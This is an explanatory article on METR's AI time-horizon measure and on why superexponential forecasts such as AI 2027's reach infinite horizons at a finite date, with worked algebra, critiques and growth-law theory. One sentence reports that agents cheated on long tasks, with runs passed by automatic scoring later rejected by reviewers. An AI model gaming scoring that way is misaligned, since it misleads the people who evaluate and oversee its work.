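# Infinite time horizons at a finite date in superexponential forecasts of AI agents

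## What is an AI agent's time horizon, and how fast has it grown?

An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A task's length is the time skilled people take to do it. An agent here is a language model connected to software that lets it run programs, read the results and continue for many steps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025, and within weeks forecasters were extending its trend line to estimate when AI would take over programming.

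In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) extended the trend to produce the coding forecast for AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. On one of their curves, each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If that curve starts in March 2025 with their central estimates, the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years. For later dates, the formula returns a complex number, one that contains a multiple of the square root of −1, which cannot be a length of time. Lifland gave growth of this kind a probability of 45%, and Jurkovic gave it 40%.

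### How METR measures a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning, for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed professionals with about five years' experience as they attempted most of the tasks. The easiest tasks take seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script from their names. One of the harder ones takes eight hours and involves writing custom graphics-chip code to make a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster.

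A task's baseline time is the geometric mean of the times of only the testers who finished it, so times of one hour and four hours give a baseline of two hours. For 21 tasks, the researchers had no human times and made their own estimates.

Next the agent attempts each task, about eight times over, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. The longer a task takes people, the less often agents succeed at it. To turn that pattern into a single number, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1, to the agent's results against the logarithm of baseline time:

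p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

In this formula, p is the agent's chance of success, t is the task's baseline time, and h and β are fitted separately for each agent. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, only ratios of times matter. Going from one hour to two lowers the agent's odds of success by the same factor as going from ten hours to twenty.

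An agent with h = 120 minutes and β = 0.86 has a 50% horizon of two hours. For a 24-minute task, log 120 − log 24 is 1.61, using natural logarithms. Multiplying by 0.86 gives 1.38, and σ(1.38) is 0.80, so the agent's 80% horizon is 24 minutes. For a ten-hour task, the same steps give −1.38 and a success rate of 0.20. The fivefold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

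On the same curve, the horizon at a 99% success rate is only 34 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent runs for two hours. The agent's chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

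METR also restricts what counts as one task. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a thousand one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one. The parts of a long task must depend on each other, as when someone debugs a complicated system and each repair exposes a fault that makes sense only to someone who knows about the earlier ones.

The same agent could have a time horizon of minutes or hours, depending on which humans are timed. METR's testers are unfamiliar with a task when they start, like a new hire or a freelancer. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on some of METR's internal software fixes, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times but were lower than those predicted from the maintainers' times.

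### From two seconds to a working week

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, reached 110 minutes, nearly twelve doublings in about six years. The trend line that Kwa and colleagues fitted to the leading models of the period doubles every 207 days, or roughly seven months. Their 95% confidence interval, which reflects random variation in the tasks and attempts sampled, runs from 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days.

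There were already signs of faster growth. o3 was well above the trend line, and the models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of 143 days. Kwa and colleagues put little weight on this recent trend because it was based on only seven models, but it has held in later releases. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that, as of October 2026, METR's estimate of the doubling time for the period after 2023 was about 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158.

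The pace surprised people close to the work. In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and Cotra's median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Anthropic had released that model two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

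That estimate had a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. To locate the point where an agent fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the agent fails, and it had few that Opus 4.6 failed. The larger suite that METR (2026) introduced in January had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, of which only five had measured human times and the rest had estimates. Cheating added to the uncertainty. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that the automatic scoring had passed.

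In May 2026 METR added a notice to its results saying that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that task suite. Some tasks in the original collection take people 30 hours, but there were too few long tasks to estimate horizons above 16 hours precisely. METR publishes only estimates it considers reliable, and its page listed no horizon for some later models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

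On November 20, 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones did, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the technology news outlet The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

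In 2025 Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their long-run trend and estimated that the time horizon would reach one working month in the middle of 2029. Going from a working week to a working month takes only about two doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take seven or eight months, which suggests 2027 instead.

These figures are for work that a program can check. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, which requires judgment, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

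The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. Kwa and colleagues point out that an unluckily hard or easy set of tasks shifts every model's horizon in the same direction, which mostly doesn't change the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But an error in the human times as large as the usual difference between testers would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

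A subtler problem is that the formula uses the logarithm of human time, which assumes that each doubling of that time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption and used data from 228 tasks and 26 AIs to estimate how difficulty changes with human time. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but that the assumption holds fairly well elsewhere. An agent's time horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A series of quick doublings may be partly due to where on the scale it happens.

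There are no measurements of time horizons far beyond a working week, so when a forecast gives a horizon of a year or a century, the number comes from extending a curve.

### Doubling times, work time and the coding milestones

Forecasters describe those curves by their doubling times. Growth is exponential if every doubling of the horizon takes equally long, subexponential if each doubling takes longer than the last, and superexponential if each takes less time than the last.

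In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) defines superexponential growth as growth that eventually overtakes every exponential, which requires the doubling time to keep shrinking towards zero. If the doubling time drops from seven months to four and then stays at four, growth is faster but still exponential.

Some forecasts plot the time horizon against effective compute instead of calendar date. Effective compute is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms and data. For example, ten times the computing power, used three times as efficiently, counts as thirty times the effective compute.

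Horizons are measured in work time. A week is 40 hours, a month about 167 and a year 2,000, so a one-year task would take one person a year of full-time work. Work time is easy to confuse with calendar time, in which a year has 8,760 hours, more than four times as many.

Forecasters care about long horizons mainly because of what an agent with one could do. The milestone in AI 2027 is the superhuman coder, an AI that does all the coding at an AI company far faster and more cheaply than its best engineers. Under Lifland and Jurkovic's definition, the company could use 5% of its computing power to run thirty times as many agents as it has human research engineers, each finishing coding tasks thirty times as fast as the best engineer. Later forecasts from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, use a weaker milestone, the automated coder, which can replace a company's whole coding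 staff.

Nobody knows what time horizon a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic's central estimate was a month and a half, at 80% success. Lifland's was ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. Lifland argued that METR's tasks are tidier than real work, so a ten-year horizon on tasks like METR's might correspond to six months on real work.

The shape of the curve makes an enormous difference over such distances. In March 2025 the best 80% horizon was 15 minutes. Ten work-years is 20,000 hours, 80,000 times as long, or a little over sixteen doublings. Lifland and Jurkovic's central estimate for the doubling time at the start was 4.5 months, and their three kinds of growth then give the following, before any allowance for AI speeding up AI research:

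| Growth | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time from 15 minutes to ten work-years |
|---|---|---|
| Subexponential | 10% longer | 168 months |
| Exponential | equally long | 73 months |
| Superexponential | 10% shorter | 37 months |

All three curves start at the same point and at the same speed. By the second doubling they differ by about two weeks, far too little to detect in data as noisy as METR's.

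## Why do ever-shorter doubling times lead to infinity on a fixed date?

An endless series of doublings can fit into a finite time if the doubling times shrink fast enough. Ord's example is a model of runaway AI progress that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff built on this fact in 1985. Suppose that computing speed doubles in two years, and that AI researchers running on the faster machines then work twice as fast. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total time, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, gets as close to four years as one likes but never reaches it after any finite number of doublings. Computing speed therefore passes any given finite value before the four years are up.

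Lifland and Jurkovic's superexponential curve for the time horizon has the same structure, but each doubling takes 90% as long as the previous one, compared with 50% in Solomonoff's. Their reason for the shrinking also differs from his. They thought that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks might take less AI progress than going from one hour to two, because long-horizon reasoning generalizes easily from short tasks to long ones. Their model adds any speedup from AI doing AI research separately.

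### Adding up the doubling times

The first doubling takes time T0, and the doubling factor d is the ratio of each doubling time to the one before. The doubling times are then T0, dT0, d²T0 and so on. With T0 = 4.5 months and d = 0.9, the horizon goes from 15 minutes to 30 in 4.5 months, from 30 minutes to an hour in another 4.05 months, and from one hour to two in another 3.65 months.

To find how long n doublings take together, write out their sum, S, and below it the same sum multiplied by d:

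S = T0 + dT0 + d²T0 + … + d^(n−1) T0

dS = dT0 + d²T0 + … + d^(n−1) T0 + d^n T0

Almost every term appears in both lines. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves S − dS = T0 − d^n T0, and dividing both sides by 1 − d gives

S = T0 (1 − d^n) / (1 − d)

If d is below 1, d^n shrinks towards zero as n grows. For d = 0.9, it is 0.35 after ten doublings and 0.005 after fifty. The total time therefore approaches T0/(1 − d) but never exceeds it. For the AI 2027 inputs, that limit is 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. Counting from March 2025, the blow-up date is December 2028.

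The late doublings have to be absurdly fast for this to work. The fiftieth takes about 19 hours and the hundredth about six minutes.

Each doubling takes the same fraction, 1 − d, of the time left until the blow-up. This is because after n doublings, the time left is d^n T0/(1 − d), and the next doubling takes d^n T0. At d = 0.9, the fraction is a tenth, so if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the blow-up is 45 months from the start. With ten months to go, a doubling takes one month.

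The predicted date of infinity moves later if the doubling time fails to shrink. Suppose a forecaster assumes that each doubling takes 90% as long as the one before (d = 0.9) and measures a current doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecast then reaches infinity in 45 months. If the doubling time is still 4.5 months a year later, infinity is again 45 months away, so the predicted date has moved a year later.

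If d is 1 or more, the sum of the doubling times grows without limit, so there is no blow-up. Shortening each doubling time by a fixed percentage, however small, always produces a blow-up, but some doubling times shrink towards zero too slowly to produce one.

### From the sum to a formula for the horizon

Lifland and Jurkovic described their curve in words, and their code computed only how long it takes to reach a given horizon. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal inverted that calculation to get the horizon at a given time.

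Start from the formula for S, and write t for the time that n doublings take. Rearranging gives

d^n = 1 − (1 − d)t/T0

The right-hand side is the fraction of the waiting time still left, which falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the blow-up.

After n doublings the horizon is H0 × 2^n, where H0 is the starting horizon. To bring in the expression for d^n, write 2 as a power of d. If p = ln 2 / ln(1/d), then 2 = d^(−p), and so 2^n = (d^n)^(−p). Substituting gives the closed form:

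H(t) = H0 × (1 − (1 − d)t/T0)^(−p), where p = ln 2 / ln(1/d)

For d = 0.9, p is about 6.58, so each halving of the time left before the blow-up multiplies the horizon by 2^6.58, or about 96. The 15-minute horizon grows to 24 hours, or three working days, after 22.5 months, which is halfway to the blow-up. The next three halvings bring it to a little over one work-year at just under 34 months, 109 work-years at 39 months, and more than 10,000 work-years at 42 months.

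The horizon is finite until 45 months. At 45 months the bracket is zero, and raising zero to a negative power means dividing by zero. After that the bracket is negative, and a negative number raised to the power −6.58 is a complex number.

### The same curve as a law of growth

The closed form also solves a simple differential equation, which makes it easier to compare with other models of explosive growth. Write t* for T0/(1 − d), the time until the blow-up, so that the bracket becomes 1 − t/t*. Differentiating gives

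dH/dt = (p/t*) × H0 × (1 − t/t*)^(−p−1)

By the closed form, 1 − t/t* equals (H/H0)^(−1/p). Putting that in removes t from the right-hand side:

dH/dt = kH^(1 + 1/p), where k = p / (t* × H0^(1/p))

If the exponent on H were 1, the horizon would grow at a rate proportional to its size, which is exponential growth. At d = 0.9, the exponent is about 1.15. Ord discusses the general equation dA/dt = kA^r, which economists often use for growth with feedback, where A is technology or AI capability. Whenever r is above 1, the solution is a power law with a vertical asymptote, so the curve passes every finite height before a fixed date and becomes infinitely steep at that date.

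With an exponent of 1.15 instead of 1, the horizon's percentage growth rate becomes 11% higher after each doubling, and these increases compound. By the time the horizon has grown from 15 minutes to ten work-years, that rate is more than five times as high, and the next doubling takes about 25 days.

### Arrival times from the April 2025 inputs

Both curves in the table start from 15 minutes in March 2025 and take 4.5 months to double the first time, and neither includes any speedup from AI doing AI research. The superexponential curve has d = 0.9.

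| 80% horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Superexponential | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month | 9.4 | 28 months | 42 months |
| Ten work-years | 16.3 | 37 months | 73 months |
| 1,200 work-years | 23.2 | 41 months | 104 months |
| One million work-years | 32.9 | 44 months | 148 months |
| Infinite | no finite number | 45 months | never |

Extending the time horizon from ten work-years to 1,200 takes two and a half years on the exponential curve, where each doubling takes 4.5 months, but about four months on the superexponential curve. By the time the superexponential horizon is long enough to matter for automating software work, most of the wait is over, and even very large differences in the target horizon change the forecast date by only months.

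Ever-shorter doubling times make the forecasters' disagreement over the target matter less. Jurkovic's target of a month and a half and Lifland's of ten years are reached 28 months apart on the exponential curve, but only 8 months apart on the superexponential curve, after 29 and 37 months respectively.

The doubling factor matters much more. titotal criticized Lifland and Jurkovic for fixing it at 0.9 in every simulation, with no range around it and no explanation of why they had chosen that number. With the other inputs unchanged, other values give these results:

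| Doubling factor d | Exponent in the growth law | Ten work-years | Blow-up | Blow-up date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1.23 | 28 months | 30 months | September 2027 |
| 0.90 | 1.15 | 37 months | 45 months | December 2028 |
| 0.92 | 1.12 | 42 months | 56 months | November 2029 |
| 0.95 | 1.07 | 51 months | 90 months | September 2032 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 73 months | never | none |

If d rises from 0.9 to 0.95, each doubling takes 5% less time than the last instead of 10% less. This doubles the time to the blow-up, because the formula divides by 1 − d. The time becomes more sensitive to d as d approaches 1. At 0.98 the blow-up would be almost 19 years away, and at 0.99 more than 37.

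Changing d from 0.85 to 0.95 moves the date of a ten-year horizon by 23 months, but it moves the date of an infinite horizon by five years. A forecaster could therefore be roughly right about when agents reach a long but finite horizon and badly wrong about when the horizon becomes infinite.

In May 2025, Lifland added uncertainty about the shrinkage rate, and the median forecast from this part of the model moved by only one month. The median can stay almost where it was even if the rate is important, because a spread of values around the old one makes some simulated futures faster and others slower.

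### Starting from 15 nanoseconds

The expression T0/(1 − d) doesn't depend on the starting horizon or the target. titotal objected that, with the same first doubling time and the same d, the curve could start at a horizon of a nanosecond and still reach a horizon of a trillion years before the same fixed date, even if a superhuman coder required one that long.

According to titotal, the Reddit user mambo-12345 tried something like this on the actual simulation, changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. No human task is that short, and an agent with that horizon could do nothing useful. The most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035. With the real starting horizon and Lifland's inputs, the most likely year was also 2026, and the median was August 2027.

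The starting horizon made some difference to the full model, moving the median by about eight years. The simulation mixes different kinds of growth, and fewer than half of its runs use the superexponential curve. Fifteen nanoseconds is 60 billion times shorter than 15 minutes, so starting there adds nearly 36 doublings. At a constant 4.5 months each, those doublings take more than 13 years. On the superexponential curve with central inputs, they delay a ten-year horizon by only eight months, from month 37 to just before month 45.

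The change barely affects the simulations that use the superexponential curve, so the peak of the forecast stays where it was. The peak comes earlier than the 45-month blow-up because the simulation also includes shorter first doublings and lets AI speed up research. The test is a fair criticism of that part of the model, because a forecast of when AI will take over programming shouldn't give almost the same answer for agents that can do an hour of work and agents that can't do anything.

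titotal did not think that this alone made the curve invalid. A formula that breaks down eventually can still be a good approximation for a while, and Lifland and Jurkovic stop using theirs once the horizon reaches the level a superhuman coder needs. But titotal called it "a weird curve, with some weird properties" and wanted strong evidence for choosing it over other superexponential curves.

### Moving the whole curve to the right

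Lifland's first answer came in the May 2025 update to the forecast, before titotal's critique. Lifland wrote that anyone who greatly lowers the starting horizon should also lower the probability that growth is already superexponential at that point, since the arguments for superexponential growth are stronger at longer horizons. The updated model makes superexponential growth less likely at the start and more likely as the horizon rises. That change alone made the median forecast five months later.

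The AI Futures Project offers a fuller answer in its late 2025 *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. It accepts the algebra and gives the same formula for the blow-up, but objects that the test changes one input and holds the others fixed. It argues that doubling time depends on the agents' capability, and so on their current horizon, rather than on the date. If doublings get faster as horizons grow, then agents with much shorter horizons must have much slower doublings. Someone who lowers the starting horizon should therefore also lengthen the first doubling, so that the doubling time at a 15-minute horizon stays the same. This moves the whole curve to the right on a graph.

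To calculate that shift for the Reddit test, suppose each doubling takes 90% as long as the one before. Going backwards, each then takes 1/0.9 times as long as the one after. The doubling that starts at 15 minutes takes 4.5 months. A 15-nanosecond horizon is nearly 36 doublings earlier, when a doubling takes more than 16 years. An agent starting there would need about 159 years to reach 15 minutes, and its horizon would become infinite 45 months later.

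The growth law shows why the two sides get such different answers from the same curve. In terms of k, the time to the blow-up is

t* = p / (k × H0^(1/p))

If k stays fixed, as it should if the equation describes how AI progress works, a lower starting horizon means a later blow-up. The Reddit test held T0 fixed instead. Keeping the first doubling at 4.5 months with a starting horizon 60 billion times shorter requires a k more than 43 times as large, so the test in effect made AI progress far faster at every horizon.

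The reply fixes the 15-nanosecond case and also works for less extreme ones. If the best agents in March 2025 had been one doubling behind, with a horizon of 7.5 minutes, their next doubling would have taken five months and the blow-up date would have been five months later.

However, forecasters who start from today's agents estimate the first doubling time from the recent trend rather than choosing it to suit the starting horizon. Suppose METR's human times are all wrong by the same factor, and every horizon should be 2.3 times shorter. Correcting them wouldn't change the slope of the trend, so T0 would still be 4.5 months and the formula would still put the blow-up 45 months away. A ten-year horizon would arrive one month later than it would without the correction.

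Multiplying every task length by the same constant should not change the date on which the horizon becomes infinite. Kwa and colleagues noted a weaker form of this effect for exponential growth, where long-range forecasts depend much more on the doubling rate than on constant factors in the horizon. With a constant 4.5-month doubling time, a 2.3-fold error in the horizon would shift a forecast by about five months.

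Once T0 and d are settled, the level of the horizon, which METR measures, has almost no bearing on the blow-up date. The required horizon still matters little too. The superexponential curve crosses Lifland's whole 80% range for it, from one month to 1,200 years, in 13 months. By comparison, changing d from 0.9 to 0.95 delays the ten-year horizon by 14 months.

### How well forecasters know the two numbers that matter

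The blow-up time is proportional to T0, so a percentage error in T0 causes the same percentage error in the blow-up time. Lifland and Jurkovic's 80% range for the doubling time was 2.5 to 9 months. With d = 0.9, that puts the blow-up 25 to 90 months after March 2025, or between April 2027 and September 2032.

Later estimates have varied within that range. By early December 2025, the AI Futures Project had raised its central estimate from 4.5 months to between 5.5 and 6. In 2026 it reported that Lifland had returned to 4.5 months and that Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI 2027 forecaster, had gone from 5.5 to 4. Both revised their estimates because METR's new task suite showed a faster trend and new models were continuing it. With d = 0.92, the value Lifland came to prefer, cutting the estimate from 5.5 months to 4 makes the formula's blow-up come almost 19 months sooner.

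The newer version of the model, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), keeps a superexponential trend that eventually goes to infinity, but measures each doubling in effective compute instead of time. If the first doubling takes a certain number of tenfold increases in effective compute, each later doubling takes d times as many as the one before, and the total needed for an infinite horizon is again the first amount divided by 1 − d. This gives the same date as the simple formula as long as effective compute grows at a steady exponential rate, but if that rate halves, the time left doubles.

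The evidence for d is weaker than the evidence for T0, because a trend line gives a doubling time directly, while d describes how that doubling time will change at horizons no agent has reached. To choose a value, Lifland estimated how hard different doublings would be, without looking at what the estimates implied for the formula. Comparing the step from one hour to four hours with the step from one week to four weeks implied a d of about 0.93. Comparing the step from one to four weeks with the step from one to four years implied about 0.7. With T0 = 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 64 months if d is 0.93 and after 15 months if d is 0.7.

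Lifland settled on a median of 0.92, partly because 0.7 fits past data badly, and said that this was not very strong evidence about d. The two estimates also give reason to doubt that any single value is right. They suggest that doublings get easier slowly at first and then much faster, whereas the formula shortens each doubling by the same percentage. Lifland reached the same conclusion but found no better function that was comparably simple.

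The date is still easy to calculate by hand if d changes partway. If d is 0.93 until the horizon reaches one work-month and 0.7 from then on, the first stretch takes about 32 months and the infinitely many doublings after it take less than eight months in total. The horizon becomes infinite after 39 months, six months sooner than with a constant d of 0.9, even though it grows more slowly throughout the first stretch, which is all that anyone could have checked before d changed.

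## Does all faster-than-exponential growth reach infinity?

Some faster-than-exponential growth never reaches infinity. If doubling times shrink towards zero slowly enough, they still add up to an infinite total, so the time horizon overtakes every exponential but stays finite on every date. The AI 2027 curve reaches infinity because each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before. Lifland and Jurkovic argued that the time horizon gets easier to extend as it gets longer, which supports faster doublings but does not determine how quickly the doubling times shrink.

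### Doubling times that shrink too slowly

Suppose the second doubling takes half as long as the first, the third takes a third as long, and the nth takes 1/n as long. In units of the first doubling, the total time is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8 + …

Grouping the terms shows that this sum has no limit. The terms 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, because both are at least 1/4. The four terms from 1/5 to 1/8 are all at least 1/8, so they also add up to more than 1/2, and so do the next eight terms. Each group adds more than 1/2, and there are infinitely many groups.

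If doubling times shrink slightly faster, the horizon can become infinite at a finite date. If the nth doubling takes 1/n^1.01 as long as the first, all the doublings together take about 100.6 times as long as the first. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after about 38 years. With 1/n², the total is only 1.64 times the first doubling, and the horizon becomes infinite after a little over seven months.

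The 1/n rule matches the AI 2027 curve poorly because its second doubling takes half as long as its first. A gentler rule, in which successive doublings take 4.5 months times 9/9, 9/10, 9/11, 9/12 and so on, starts almost the same way as the curve. The second doubling takes 10% less time than the first, as on the AI 2027 curve, but the third takes 9.1% less than the second, and the tenth takes 5.6% less than the ninth. The total time is 40.5 months × (1/9 + 1/10 + 1/11 + …). This is the sum from the 1/n rule without its first eight terms, so it also grows without limit.

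| 80% horizon | AI 2027 curve (each doubling 10% shorter) | Gentler curve (9/9, 9/10, 9/11 …) | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month | 28 months | 30 months | 42 months |
| Ten work-years | 37 months | 43 months | 73 months |
| 1,200 work-years | 41 months | 53 months | 104 months |
| One million work-years | 44 months | 64 months | 148 months |
| Infinite | 45 months | never | never |

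The first two doublings take exactly the same time on the two superexponential curves, and the third differs by about a day. The curves reach ten work-years six months apart. At 45 months, when the AI 2027 curve reaches infinity, the gentler curve is at about 20 work-years.

Lifland made rough estimates of how hard different doublings of the time horizon would be. They implied that the percentage of time saved with each doubling rises at longer horizons, whereas on the gentler curve it keeps falling. This favors a horizon that reaches infinity at a finite date, but only if the savings continue through infinitely many doublings.

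### The integral condition

Ord uses the growth law to distinguish growth that reaches infinity at a finite date from growth that doesn't. The law has the form dA/dt = f(A), where A is some measure of AI capability and f(A) is its rate of growth at each level. For the AI 2027 curve, f(A) is proportional to A^1.15.

At level A, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times for every level from the start, A0, to infinity gives the date of the blow-up:

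t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A0 to ∞

If the integral is finite, A passes every finite level before t*; otherwise, A does not reach infinity at any finite date. The growth rate f(A) must also stay above zero at every level of A, or growth stops. Kendiukhov (2020) derived the same integral in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*.

For exponential growth, f(A) = A, and the time needed to reach a level A is ln A minus a constant, which rises without limit, so there is no blow-up. For f(A) = A log A, the time is ln(ln A) minus a constant, which also rises without limit, but very slowly. For a number with a million digits, ln(ln A) is still below 15. For f(A) = A^1.15, starting from A = 1, the time approaches a limit of 1/0.15, or about 6.67, so A reaches infinity at a finite time.

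The table shows how A grows under several laws, leaving out constants. Most of the rows come from Ord.

| Growth law f(A) | A over time | Infinite at a finite date? |
|---|---|---|
| A | e^t | no |
| A log A | e^(e^t) | no |
| A log A log(log A) | e^(e^(e^t)) | no |
| A (log A)² | e^(1/(t* − t)) | yes |
| A^1.15 | 1/(t* − t)^6.7 | yes |
| A² | 1/(t* − t) | yes |

If A grows at a rate proportional to A log A, its growth is double-exponential, meaning that the logarithm of A grows exponentially. The logarithm of A measures the number of doublings so far, n, so the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to n and the doubling time shrinks as 1/n. On the gentler curve in the earlier table, the number of doublings plus a constant doubles every 28 months.

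The roboticist Hans Moravec explored this boundary in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003). He solved dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n) and got x = (n/(n − t))^n, which is infinite at t = n. The AI 2027 curve has this form, with n about 6.58. Raising n brings the exponent closer to 1 and postpones the infinity, but no finite n removes it. Moravec then replaced the power with x(1 + log x) and got a double exponential, which stays finite at every finite time, but when he squared the logarithm, the solution again reached infinity at a finite time.

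Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date can at first lag far behind growth that never does. One example compares a growth rate of A log A, which produces a double exponential, with a power-law rate of A^1.15, starting both at A = e, about 2.72. At t = 5, A has 65 digits under the double exponential but is only 2.4 million under the power law. The power law then reaches infinity at t = 5.74, while the double exponential stays finite at every date. This happens because A^1.15 is smaller than A log A over most of the range below about 470 million, but larger everywhere above it. Whether A reaches infinity at a finite date depends on f at arbitrarily high levels, and the behavior of f at lower levels affects only when that happens.

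Ord gives a case in which A log A could arise naturally. Let A be the number of AI researchers working on better AI, and suppose each one's contribution grows with log A because researchers benefit a little from each other's work. Their total contribution then grows as A log A.

According to Ord, the futurist Ray Kurzweil had likewise preferred the double exponential, partly because it avoids a vertical asymptote and he found it hard to see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. Kurzweil also thought that long-run data already showed double-exponential growth. Ord considers the range of growth laws between exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity at a finite date narrow, at least while feedback is continuous. A slight tendency for ideas to get harder to find would push growth out of that range.

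In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones call growth a Type I explosion if growth rates rise without bound but stay finite at any time, and a Type II explosion if output becomes infinite in finite time. They place Kurzweil's forecast in Type I and that of the writer Vernor Vinge in Type II. In their models, fully automating the production of goods leads to a Type I explosion if technology also keeps improving at a steady rate, while fully automating the production of ideas leads to a Type II explosion.

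### Feedback that arrives in rounds

In a differential equation, every improvement can speed up the next one immediately. Ord argues that AI can't improve itself that way, because each new system must go through design, training and deployment before it can help build its successor. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time.

A quantity that would reach infinity at a finite date under continuous growth can stay finite if it grows in discrete rounds. Under the law dA/dt = A², starting from A = 1, A becomes infinite at t = 1. If A instead increases by A² once per round, and each round lasts one unit of time, its successive values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. A is finite after any number of rounds because each round adds a finite amount.

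If rounds can get shorter, infinitely many may fit into a finite time, like Solomonoff's doublings. Ord proves that A blows up exactly when two conditions hold:

- The lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite total.
- The gains from all the rounds add up to infinity.

A can reach infinity at a finite date only if infinitely many rounds finish by then, which requires the round lengths to have a finite total. The gains from those rounds must also add up to infinity, or A will stay below some finite level.

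If rounds shorten too slowly, A never becomes infinite, however large the gain from each round. For example, if each round multiplies A by 2^A but the nth round takes 1/n as long as the first, A grows extremely fast but is still finite at every date. If the nth round instead adds only 1/n to A but takes 1/n^1.01 as long as the first, A becomes infinite after about a hundred times the length of the first round, even though each round adds less than the one before.

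A minimum round length therefore rules out a blow-up. If no round can take less than a week, at most 52 fit into a year.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades, while designing a better pretraining process takes months. An agent can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the model stays the same. Ord concludes that when feedback comes in rounds, growth is by default superexponential but never infinite.

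The theorem shows what a blow-up would require, but it doesn't establish that rounds have a minimum length. That is a claim about physical processes, and it rests on Ord's judgment of how AI development works. His judgment is strong, though, because even a very small minimum is enough to prevent a blow-up.

### Solomonoff's four years

Ord's series of two years, one year, six months and so on simplifies a model in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). It meets both of Ord's conditions. The round lengths add up to four years, and computing speed doubles in each round, so the gains have no limit.

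Now suppose that no new generation of chips can take less than three months. The rounds last 24, 12 and 6 months, and every later round lasts 3 months. After four years, computing speed is 32 times its starting level instead of infinite. It keeps doubling every three months, which is very fast but still exponential.

Solomonoff's own equations have no rounds. They track c, the combined size of the human and artificial computer science community, and x, the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1:

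dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

In the first equation, R is the rate of spending on AI, so the community grows faster as computing gets cheaper. In the second, the cost of computing falls faster as the community grows. Solomonoff chose the constant A so that human researchers alone would halve the cost of computing every four years. When artificial research capacity equals human research capacity, the cost halves every two years.

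For any positive rate of spending, c becomes infinite at a finite time. This takes less than five years if each year's spending could buy, at the starting prices, machines equal to the entire human community. At a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and at a hundredth a little over 21. These equations assume that a cheaper chip adds researchers as soon as someone invents it, without allowing time to build a factory or make the chips.

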